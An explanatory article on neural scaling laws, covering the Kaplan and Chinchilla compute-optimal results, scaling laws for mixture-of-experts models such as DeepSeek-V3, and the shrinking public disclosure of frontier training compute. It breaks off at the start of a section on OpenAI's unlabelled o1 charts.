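# Published scaling laws and undisclosed frontier training practice

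## What the published scaling laws measure and what developers stopped disclosing

A scaling law in machine learning is a fitted equation that predicts how well a model will perform from its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results and extend it to predict the performance of a much larger model before training it. The method matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a developer can usually afford to train the largest one only once.

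Researchers mostly at OpenAI published the first of the two best-known scaling laws in 2020, and DeepMind published the second in 2022. Both papers give their constants, model sizes and procedures, so anyone can check or reuse them. They cover only one stage of training in one kind of network. Developers of the most capable models have since added other stages and changed the network, and several of the largest developers publish few of the numbers needed to check whether the old equations still fit.

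### The quantities in the equations

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens produces a general predictor of text.

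Pretraining loss is the average error in that prediction. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gave the right tokens a geometric mean probability of about 13.5 per cent. Lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text can't be predicted perfectly.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run, not a speed. For a dense transformer, that is, a network of the now standard design that uses all its parameters for every token, there is a convenient approximation:

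C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, show where the 6 comes from. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, which costs 2N. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, 4N. The sum is 6N per token. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, so its pretraining took roughly 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

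The 6ND approximation leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. This omission matters little for short texts. For a network 8,192 units wide, the omitted computation equals the counted computation only at a length of about 98,000 tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used a fuller count in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters.

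### Two laws, two ways to spend a budget

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute when the other two were not limiting it. It depended only slightly on the network's shape, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5 per cent, and a tenfold increase in efficiently used compute lowered it by about 11 per cent.

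"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. The optimal number of parameters (N) grew with compute (C) as C^0.73, while the optimal number of training tokens (D) grew only as C^0.27. The most efficient run stopped well before the model had learned all it could from its data. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data". Developers built accordingly, training GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on around 300 billion tokens each.

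In the 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues also warned against extrapolating their laws too far. Under their recipe, data grows so slowly with compute that the loss predicted from compute eventually drops below what that much data could support. They estimated that this happens near 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must break down there or earlier. Gopher's training budget, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, was within that range.

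Hoffmann and colleagues reopened the question with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each and noted which run had the lowest loss at every level of compute.
- They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, varied the model size within each, and located the bottom of the resulting valley.
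- They fitted one equation to all the final losses.

The equation has the form L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and with the fitted constants it reads:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is itself unpredictable. The middle term is the penalty for using a finite network, and the last is the penalty for training it on finite data. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the equation gives a size penalty of about 0.05 and a data penalty of about 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss therefore came from too little data. A model a quarter of the size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, would have penalties of 0.08 and 0.16, for a loss of 1.94 with similar compute.

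DeepMind built that second model, Chinchilla. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the 57. The comparison is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but weaker evidence for the exact curve, because Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale and none in between.

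The 2022 paper's main explanation for the disagreement concerns the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to the parameters, which developers lower over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models and read off losses partway through. A model halfway along a long schedule has not yet had its rate lowered, so its loss looks worse than that of a model whose schedule ended at that point. Such readings undervalue shorter runs and bias the fit towards larger models. The 2020 team had tested schedules on a model of 3 million parameters and found that the choice made little difference provided the rate fell almost to zero at the end. Readings from the middle of a run do not meet that condition. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 text on the field, gives much the same explanation.

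Model size also contributed. Many of the 2020 runs used models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight bend in the curve, so projections from small models differ from those from large ones. The bend persisted at the top of their own range, and they warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size for very large compute budgets.

The rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from the 2022 results. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N². A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP then implies a model with about 91 billion parameters, trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens.

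The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is less well supported than it looks, because only the first two of the paper's three methods agree with it. The table for the first method pairs 1 billion parameters with 20.2 billion tokens, and 10 billion with 205.1 billion. The third method, a fitted equation, pairs 67 billion parameters with 4.1 trillion tokens in the appendix, or about 61 per parameter. For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, the two papers yield three quite different models.

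| Basis | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | about 1 trillion | about 0.2 trillion | about 0.2 |
| Rule of 20 tokens per parameter | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted equation | about 53 billion | about 3.2 trillion | about 60 |

The top row extrapolates a law fitted on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters far beyond that range, and the bottom row interpolates between entries in the appendix. Hoffmann and colleagues nevertheless gave very narrow error bars for the third method, with a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that links model size to compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed their data and re-examined those intervals.

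Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs only 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. Choosing between 53 and 91 billion parameters therefore makes little difference to the compute needed, but a trillion-parameter model would need much more.

### What the equations leave out

Neither paper fitted a law for sparse networks such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks and leave most of their parameters idle. These models have two parameter counts, the total and the number active for one token, but the equation has only one N. The later paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues, mentions a mixture-of-experts model with 1.7 trillion parameters but does not include the type in its fit.

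The equations also cover only pretraining. Developers then train the model on further examples and with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. In 2023, leaving out these later stages still seemed to matter little for predicting exam performance. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, found that the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, and concluded that the model's exam skills came mainly from pretraining.

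The published laws also leave out inference, the computation that a finished model spends on answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. A developer with millions of users also spends roughly 2N FLOP on every token the model handles, so it may prefer a small model trained on far more data than the rule prescribes, a practice known as overtraining. A model with 23 billion parameters trained on 7.3 trillion tokens, about 320 per parameter, uses the same 10²⁴ FLOP in training as the 91-billion-parameter model. The 2022 equation predicts that their losses differ by less than 0.01, yet the smaller model needs only a quarter of the compute for each token of an answer. A ratio far above 20 therefore doesn't show that a developer has rejected the law.

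Loss is an average over all text, but users care about whether a program runs or a proof is correct. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether steady gains in loss would carry over to useful tasks, and cautioned that a smooth curve might hide abrupt changes in ability. Chinchilla's exam results suggest that lower loss helps task scores, but do not give a formula for how much.

Even where a scaling law applies, its constants depend on how a developer splits text into tokens and which text it uses for testing, so a loss of 1.9 at one company cannot be compared with a loss of 1.9 at another. The best split of compute between model size and data seems to vary less. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated one of their methods on a different web collection and on computer code, the exponents for size and data were again each close to one half. However, none of their runs completed a full pass through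 the training data, and they left repeated data to later work.

Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, takes a more favourable view of the old laws. He argues that C should stand for "logical compute", the work that a dense reference model would need to achieve the same result, whatever shortcuts a developer uses. On this reading, sparse networks, lower numerical precision and better software do not change the law, but reduce the resources needed to reach a given point on the curve.

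Lu's argument has some merit, since the relation between compute and loss has kept its shape through many changes of technique. But he offers an interpretation without a new fit. Under his definition, an outsider could place a real model on the curve only by knowing how much logical compute the developer gets from each unit of hardware and energy, which is the kind of figure companies keep private. Lu also addresses only the loss curve and gives no rate at which reinforcement learning or longer answers improve task scores.

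### How disclosure shrank

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues could list the parameter count and number of training tokens for each of the largest dense models of the day, including models from several companies. Soon afterward, some developers stopped disclosing these figures for new models.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer pretrained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld further details about the architecture, including the model's size, and about the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

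The same document reports a scaling law that accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses, where c is the loss that more compute cannot remove. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began.

OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast the share of problems GPT-4 would solve on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were mostly accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

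A scaling law of the earlier type held for a leading model in 2023, but outsiders could not use it. The GPT-4 Technical Report omits the values of the law's constants a, b and c, and its charts set GPT-4's compute equal to 1. Readers can see how steeply the loss fell but cannot tell whether the run took 10²⁴ FLOP or a hundred times that.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated that GPT-4 had about 17 trillion parameters and was trained on about 28 trillion tokens. It combined OpenAI's chart with the 2020 law and assumed that losses on code and on ordinary language are comparable. By C = 6ND, training would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times Gopher's training compute. The estimate is not credible for GPT-4, but it shows how misleading a published law can be when the developer has removed the units from its chart.

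According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), OpenAI kept to this policy with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, publishing no parameter counts for either, and Anthropic has not released architectural details of its deployed Claude models. Meta, by contrast, gave the sizes of its Llama 3 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

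The broadest measurement of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the third edition, assessed 13 companies and found an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Training data, training compute, and the use and effects of models were among the most opaque areas. IBM scored 95. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four others formed a middle group with an average of 36, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14.

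The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. According to Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added indicators, raised the bar for several others, and scored four companies for the first time. In *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, Stanford HAI also asks readers to keep the new criteria in mind. The average in 2023 was 37, so part of the fall is a return to about the starting level under a stricter test.

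Some of the decline is real, though. Wan and colleagues point to companies that stopped disclosing figures they had once given, which a change of scoring rules cannot explain. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the highest scorers, reported its training compute (6.00 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but none of these in 2025.

A company that releases a model's parameters for download does not necessarily disclose how it trained the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30. Anyone can count the parameters of such a model, but they cannot tell from the file how many tokens or FLOP went into training it, which are the other two quantities in C = 6ND.

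Nine of the index's indicators concern compute, including the total for the final run, the total including research, the hardware, the duration and the environmental impact. They reflect an older picture of training because they don't require companies to report pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. A company could satisfy the indicator on the final run and still leave outsiders unable to tell which kind of scaling had produced the result.

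That distinction now matters because developers have changed their practice in three ways. They have adopted mixture-of-experts networks, which hold far more parameters than they use for any one token. They use growing amounts of compute on reinforcement learning for reasoning, which includes the compute needed to generate the model's many attempts at problems with checkable answers. They also let finished models use more compute on a single question, through extended reasoning, repeated attempts or several agents working in parallel. Some developers still fit pretraining laws, and some have published detailed laws for the newer stages. Others have shown a trend but withheld its scale. For example, OpenAI's 2024 charts for its reasoning model o1 have no numbers on their compute axes.

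## Mixture-of-experts models and laws fitted to dense networks

Dense scaling laws use a single parameter count, N. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has two counts, total parameters and parameters active for any one token, and neither fits well as N. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion total parameters for DeepSeek's December 2024 model, with 37 billion active per token. Using the total count in C = 6ND overstates the training compute by a factor of 18, while using the active count in the loss equation ignores 634 billion parameters that training also adjusted.

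### Routing and the two parameter counts

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part relates a token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. An MoE model replaces the feed-forward network in most layers with many parallel ones, the experts, and adds a router that selects a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V3 the selection works as follows:

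1. The router compares the token's internal representation, a list of numbers, with a similar list for each expert, and computes a score between 0 and 1.
2. It keeps the experts with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, and skips the rest.
3. It divides each remaining score by their sum, so that the results add up to 1 and can serve as weights.
4. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs according to the weights. It also adds the output of a shared expert, which processes every token.

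If the router could keep only two experts and they scored 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.

Without correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few favoured experts, which leaves the others undertrained and some of the hardware idle. DeepSeek corrects this by adding a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the adjustment if the expert was overloaded and raises it if the expert was underused. The adjustment affects which experts the router selects but not how much weight their outputs receive.

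The two parameter counts follow from this design. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3's parameters layer by layer. Each MoE layer has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, each with 44 million parameters. Together these experts have 11.3 billion parameters, while the layer's attention part has 187 million. Across the model's 58 MoE layers, the experts account for about 656 billion of the 671 billion parameters.

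The parameters outside the experts total roughly 14.5 billion, and every token uses nearly all of them. That leaves about 22.5 billion of the 37 billion active parameters for experts, or 0.39 billion per MoE layer, enough for nine of the layer's 257 experts.

Sparsity is the share of the network that stays idle for a given token. Some researchers count experts, which makes DeepSeek-V3 about 96.5 per cent sparse, and others count parameters, which gives 94.5 per cent. The laws below contain powers of the active share, so even this small difference affects their results, and a sparsity figure from one paper can't be used in another paper's equation unless both count the same way.

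Training compute for an MoE model depends on its active parameters, so the approximation becomes C ≈ 6N_a D, where N_a is the number of active parameters. The model still needs enough memory to hold all its parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights alone take about 1,250 gigabytes, far more than one chip can hold.

### Which developers use the design

DeepSeek has published V3's total and active parameter counts and the number of tokens it was trained on. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as MoE models, citing Google's own report on Gemini 2.5 for the latter. Google has published neither the total nor the active parameter count of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders know what kind of network it is but cannot calculate anything from that.

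OpenAI describes GPT-4 as a transformer, which could be either dense or MoE. In August 2025 the company released two open-weight MoE models, the larger of which, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion per token. This proves that OpenAI trains MoE models, but GPT-5 could still have a different design. In March 2024 xAI released the weights of Grok-1, an MoE model with 314 billion parameters that sends each token to two of eight experts. This release does not show which design Grok 4 uses. Anthropic has not disclosed whether its Claude models are dense or MoE.

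Nakamura and colleagues call MoE models "standard in state-of-the-art systems". Their three examples support this for developers that disclose their architecture. For developers that don't, the claim rests on economics. If an MoE model reaches the same loss with a fraction of the compute, a company spending heavily on training has a strong reason to build one. This is good grounds for guessing that an undisclosed model is an MoE, but not for guessing how sparse it is.

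### The 20-token rule applied to DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining therefore took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is consistent with the 2.664 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports for pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chips. Together, the two figures imply about 340 trillion useful operations per second for each chip, well within its rated maximum.

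A dense model that followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have spent the same compute very differently:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Dense model, 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 165 billion |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 165 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 400 | 20 |
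| Tokens per total parameter | 22 | 20 |
| FLOP per token when answering | 74 billion | 330 billion |

A ratio of 400 does not by itself refute the 2022 law, because two separate causes contribute to it. The first is sparsity, since an MoE model has more capacity than its active parameter count suggests and can make good use of more data. The second is overtraining to make inference cheaper.

Overtraining alone would barely raise the loss here. The 2022 equation predicts a loss of 1.88 both for a dense model with 37 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and for the 165-billion-parameter model in the table. If N is 671 billion instead, the predicted loss drops to 1.81. The equation gives no basis for choosing between the two predictions, because it was fitted to networks whose total and active parameter counts are the same.

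Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), of the Ling team at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, provide a way to estimate how much each cause contributes. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, they fitted separate laws for the best number of training tokens in dense and MoE models trained on the same data. At DeepSeek-V3's compute budget, the dense law gives about 2.6 trillion tokens and the MoE law about 5.5 trillion. On these figures, sparsity justifies roughly doubling the data, and DeepSeek used 2.7 times that larger amount.

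The effect on tokens per active parameter is larger, because training on more tokens with a fixed compute budget requires a smaller network. The ratio rises from about 12 for the dense optimum to 56 for the MoE optimum and 400 for the actual model. The larger increase, from 56 to 400, comes from overtraining.

This split is rough. Tian and colleagues fitted the two laws at budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's, and for one MoE design in which 7.8 per cent of the experts are active, whereas DeepSeek-V3 activates about 3.5 per cent. A sparser network should have a higher optimal number of tokens, so sparsity probably accounts for a larger share than estimated here. The motive for the extra tokens also has to be deduced, though this is easy because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives efficient inference as the purpose of the model's attention design and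 economical training as the purpose of its experts.

### Laws with a term for sparsity

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) published the earliest MoE law considered here, in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, a month before the dense law of 2022. They trained routed models with different network sizes and numbers of experts on English text from a collection of several trillion tokens, then measured their loss on held-out text. They concluded that the advantage of routed models over dense ones shrinks and eventually disappears as models grow.

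Tian and colleagues dispute that conclusion. They argue that the 2022 study undertrained its MoE models by using a fixed amount of data for all models, since MoE models need more tokens to reach their best performance. When they increased the data with the budget, the advantage of MoE models also grew. The dispute closely resembles the one between the two dense laws, where the optimum also depended on the training set-up.

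In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a study led from Apple, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) varied sparsity and model size together at fixed training budgets. At every budget they tested, sparser models reached lower loss if the total number of parameters was not limited. As sparsity rose, the best total parameter count increased and the best active count decreased, which left more of the budget for training tokens. When they held the total count fixed, the lowest loss occurred at an intermediate sparsity, because a network that is both small and very sparse has too little computation per token. The best sparsity rises with the size of the network and declines as the budget grows.

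Abnar and colleagues expressed this by keeping the size and data terms of the 2022 equation and adding two more terms, one that depends on sparsity alone and one that depends on sparsity and total size together.

Tian and colleagues chose a quantity that is easier to use. Their *efficiency leverage* is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. A leverage of 2 means that the MoE model gets there for half the price. They trained over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters and varied one feature of the design at a time:

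- **Share of active experts.** They kept computation per token constant and enlarged the pool of experts, so that the active share fell from 100 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Loss fell all the way, and the lowest share gave the best result at every budget.
- **Size of each expert.** Splitting the experts into more and smaller ones helped at first and then hurt. The best value of their measure of fineness, twice the network's width divided by the expert's width, was around 12.
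- **Shared experts.** One shared expert was enough in large runs.

They then combined the main effects in a single formula:

EL = Â^(α + β log G + γ(log G)²), where α = 1.23 − 0.0761 log C

EL is the efficiency leverage, G is the fineness of the experts, C is the training compute, β is −0.117 and γ is 0.0167. Â is the active share plus about 0.016, which makes the gains level off when the share is very small. Because Â is below 1 and the exponent is negative at these budgets, a smaller active share raises the leverage. The exponent becomes more negative as C grows, so this advantage increases with the budget.

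For an activation ratio of 3.1 per cent, a granularity G of 12 and a compute budget C of 10²² FLOP, the formula gives a leverage of about 7.2 if the logarithm of C is to base 10 and that of G is to base 2. With these bases, the formula reproduces both the team's forecast of more than 7 and the team's optimum for G.

The team tested the forecast with two models trained on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and its dense counterpart has 6.1 billion. The dense model therefore took just over seven times as much compute to train. Their final losses differed by about 0.01 or less, and the MoE model averaged slightly higher across the benchmarks, at 45.5 against 44.0.

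This is good evidence that large reductions in compute are possible, but weaker evidence for a factor of exactly seven. By definition, leverage compares each architecture at its best for a given budget, but both test models were heavily overtrained, with about 160 tokens per parameter for the dense model and nearly 1,200 per active parameter for the MoE model. With the same compute, a larger model of either type trained on fewer tokens might have reached a lower loss. The factor also varies between studies. Tian and colleagues note that earlier work by Ludziejewski and colleagues found reductions of more than tenfold, and attribute the gap to differences in training settings, the definition of fineness and the sparsity of the baseline.

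For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives a leverage of about 12, which would put the equivalent dense run at around 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure relies on extrapolating the law far beyond the data it was fitted to, and it could easily be wrong by a large margin.

### Why the optimum changes when cluster time replaces FLOP

All of these laws measure compute in FLOP. By that measure, the best model is always the sparsest one available, which gives engineers little help in choosing a design. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), a paper from Amazon, addresses this by measuring the same models in hours on a given cluster.

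They began with a new scaling law, fitted to about 150 training runs with between 104 million and 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total:

L = 8.46/N^0.105 + 88.3/D^0.207 + 0.183/(1 − S)^0.125 + 0.712/((1 − S)^0.557 N^0.170 G^0.951) + 0.313

N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and S the share of parameters that are inactive. G again measures how finely the experts are divided, but here it is the width of an ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert. The first two terms have the same form as in the 2022 law. The third is a penalty for sparsity that remains however large the model becomes. The fourth, the interaction term, is a further penalty that shrinks when the model is larger or its experts are finer.

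A worked example shows why greater sparsity still lowers the predicted loss. With a budget of 10²² FLOP, 5 billion active parameters and G = 4, a model can train on about 333 billion tokens. Raising S from 0.80 to 0.96 increases its total parameters from 25 to 125 billion without adding compute. The size term falls from 0.688 to 0.582, while the sparsity term rises from 0.224 to 0.273 and the interaction term from 0.008 to 0.015. The fall in the size term is roughly twice the combined rise in the other two, so the predicted loss drops from about 1.60 to 1.55.

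Sarkar and colleagues found that, at every budget they examined, loss kept falling as sparsity rose, so the best sparsity was always the highest they tried. They do not claim that the trend continues to S = 1, where the penalty terms grow without limit.

On a real cluster, however, some FLOPs take longer than others. Model FLOPs utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run converts into useful computation. It tends to be lower for sparse models because their experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips at every MoE layer. Each expert also receives only a few tokens at a time, so the chips perform many small multiplications, which are far less efficient than a few large ones. The extra parameters also take up memory, so engineers have to split the model across more machines.

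Sarkar and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed FLOP budget with the number of FLOPs a cluster can deliver, which is the combined peak speed of its chips times the length of the run times the design's utilisation. They estimated utilisation with a model built on measurements of Nvidia B200 chips. The model's average error was 9 to 13 per cent for networks of three sizes. On 512 chips, the sparsest design they compared needed 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the least sparse one.

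With this constraint, the sparsest design is no longer the best. For a cluster of 32 chips running for five days, the best design had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one under the same limits. For larger clusters and longer runs, the optimal sparsity varied between about 0.915 and 0.963, with no steady trend. In one search, with 256 chips running for 20 days, the best design had 14.5 billion active parameters and a sparsity of 0.956. A denser candidate performed more than one and a half times as many useful FLOP in the same period but had a higher predicted loss, so maximising utilisation is not the right goal either.

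DeepSeek-V3's sparsity, measured the same way, is 0.945, which is within the range the paper recommends. DeepSeek used different chips and software, so the agreement is at most weak support for the method.

The direct test was four real training runs with up to 250 billion total parameters. Their measured utilisation ranked in the predicted order. Two of the models also changed places depending on how compute was measured. The one with 126 billion parameters was ahead per FLOP over much of the run, while the one with 250 billion was ahead per unit of hardware time towards the end. The differences were small, close to the width of the smoothed loss curves.

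This result supports counting hardware time, but it does not confirm the claim about sparsity. The two models had nearly the same sparsity, 0.956 and 0.966, and differed mainly in how finely their experts were divided. The sparser one did better on the hardware measure. The claim that the optimum lies below the maximum sparsity still depends on the fitted law and the estimates of utilisation. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that their training software was fairly basic, and better software could shift the optimum.

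### Lower loss without better reasoning

The laws above predict pretraining loss, and developers use sparsity because it lowers that loss. It is less clear whether the gain carries over to reasoning. Abnar and colleagues found that loss predicted scores equally well for sparse and dense models on most of their tasks, but on reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. They suggested that such tasks depend on how much computation the model does per token, and cautioned that the result might reflect the small scale of their experiments.

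Nakamura and colleagues, based mostly at the Institute of Science Tokyo, studied this question by training families of 16-layer MoE models in three widths, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 active experts per token. Every model in the main experiment was trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematical text. The team tested recall and common sense with TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. They tested reasoning with GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and a harder variant called GSM-Plus.

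When the team added experts and kept the number of active ones constant, pretraining loss fell steadily and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose. Scores on the mathematics tests rose and then declined, even though the loss was still falling. Models with more active parameters reached a higher peak. Greater sparsity still helped with mathematics in models with few active parameters, but denser models did better when there were more. Tests of writing short Python programs showed the same reversal.

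Mathematics performance peaked at around 20 training tokens per *total* parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. Beyond this size, each expert receives too little data for reasoning, but the added capacity still helps with storing facts.

Developers now improve reasoning after pretraining, which might make up for a weakness at this stage, but the largest models still did worse than smaller ones with either of the two remedies that Nakamura and colleagues tried. One was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at each problem and strengthens the better ones. The other, tested separately, was to generate 128 answers per problem and take the most frequent. Both raised all the scores. With more than 128 answers per problem, the decline at the largest sizes eased for models with eight active experts and became steeper for models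 with two.

The result held in several checks, including tests with deeper networks and different sampling settings. But when the team removed GSM8K problems and imitations of them from the pretraining data, the pattern remained before reinforcement learning and changed somewhat after it. The team left the reason to later work. The claim that reinforcement learning cannot repair the loss of reasoning is therefore less well supported than the claim about pretrained models.

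The fixed data set is a larger limitation. When the number of training tokens is fixed, adding experts both raises sparsity and lowers the amount of data per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues accept that more data could shift the optimum towards sparser models, but adding general text may not be enough. When they trained one of their models on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion, its score rose from 27.9 to 53.5 per cent on TriviaQA but only from 31.8 to 36.3 per cent on GSM8K. They attribute the small gain on GSM8K to a shortage of good mathematical text in the larger collection.

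The Ling team's test pair had mixed results. Ling-mini-beta was trained on 57 tokens per total parameter, more than the level at which Nakamura and colleagues saw mathematics scores peak. It scored 29.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 23.7 for the dense model with nearly the same loss. It was slightly behind on GSM8K and well behind on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where it scored 35.7 against 48.0. Sparsity therefore does not harm every kind of reasoning, but these two models differed in ability despite their similar loss.

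These results suggest that DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 22 tokens per total parameter is more informative than its 400 per active parameter. The lower ratio is close to the peak that Nakamura and colleagues found, but they used less than a hundredth of DeepSeek's data, and the best ratio could well differ at a larger scale.

### How far the public laws reach

The published laws now largely match MoE practice in *form*. The more recent ones treat total and active parameters as separate variables, and all predict that greater sparsity lowers loss at a fixed number of FLOP when memory is unconstrained. Developers, including Ant Group, Apple and Amazon, have contributed much of this work. Sarkar and colleagues note that the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported a scaling law for sparsity with its Kimi K2 model.

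The gap in scale is still wide. Tian and colleagues fitted their formula at up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and tested it with an MoE model that used about 5 × 10²¹. Sarkar and colleagues fitted theirs at up to 8.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP and continued their four test runs to roughly 15 to 20 times that much compute. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, used at least 200 times as much compute as the largest of those runs.

Extrapolation over such a distance can succeed, as it did when OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss across a gap about as large as the one between the Ling team's fit and DeepSeek-V3. But OpenAI trained its small models by the same method as the large one and measured them all on the same text. An outsider who applies the Amazon or Ant Group coefficients to another company's model has neither advantage, and the coefficients depend on the data, training settings and expert design.

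Overtraining widens the gap further. The runs behind the Amazon law used at most about 70 tokens per active parameter, and Sarkar and colleagues leave longer training to future work. Tian and colleagues trained their models on more than three times the optimal number of tokens, to imitate common practice, but they derived their published optimum for data from a single MoE design. Neither group tested a model near DeepSeek-V3's combination of 94.5 per cent sparsity, 400 tokens per active parameter and more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

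## OpenAI's o1 charts and their unnumbered compute axes

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, a language model that writes a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. The announcement included two scatter plots in which accuracy rises steadily as compute increases. Neither plot has numbers on its compute axis, so readers could not tell how much compute OpenAI had used or how much more the next improvement would require.

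### What the two charts plot

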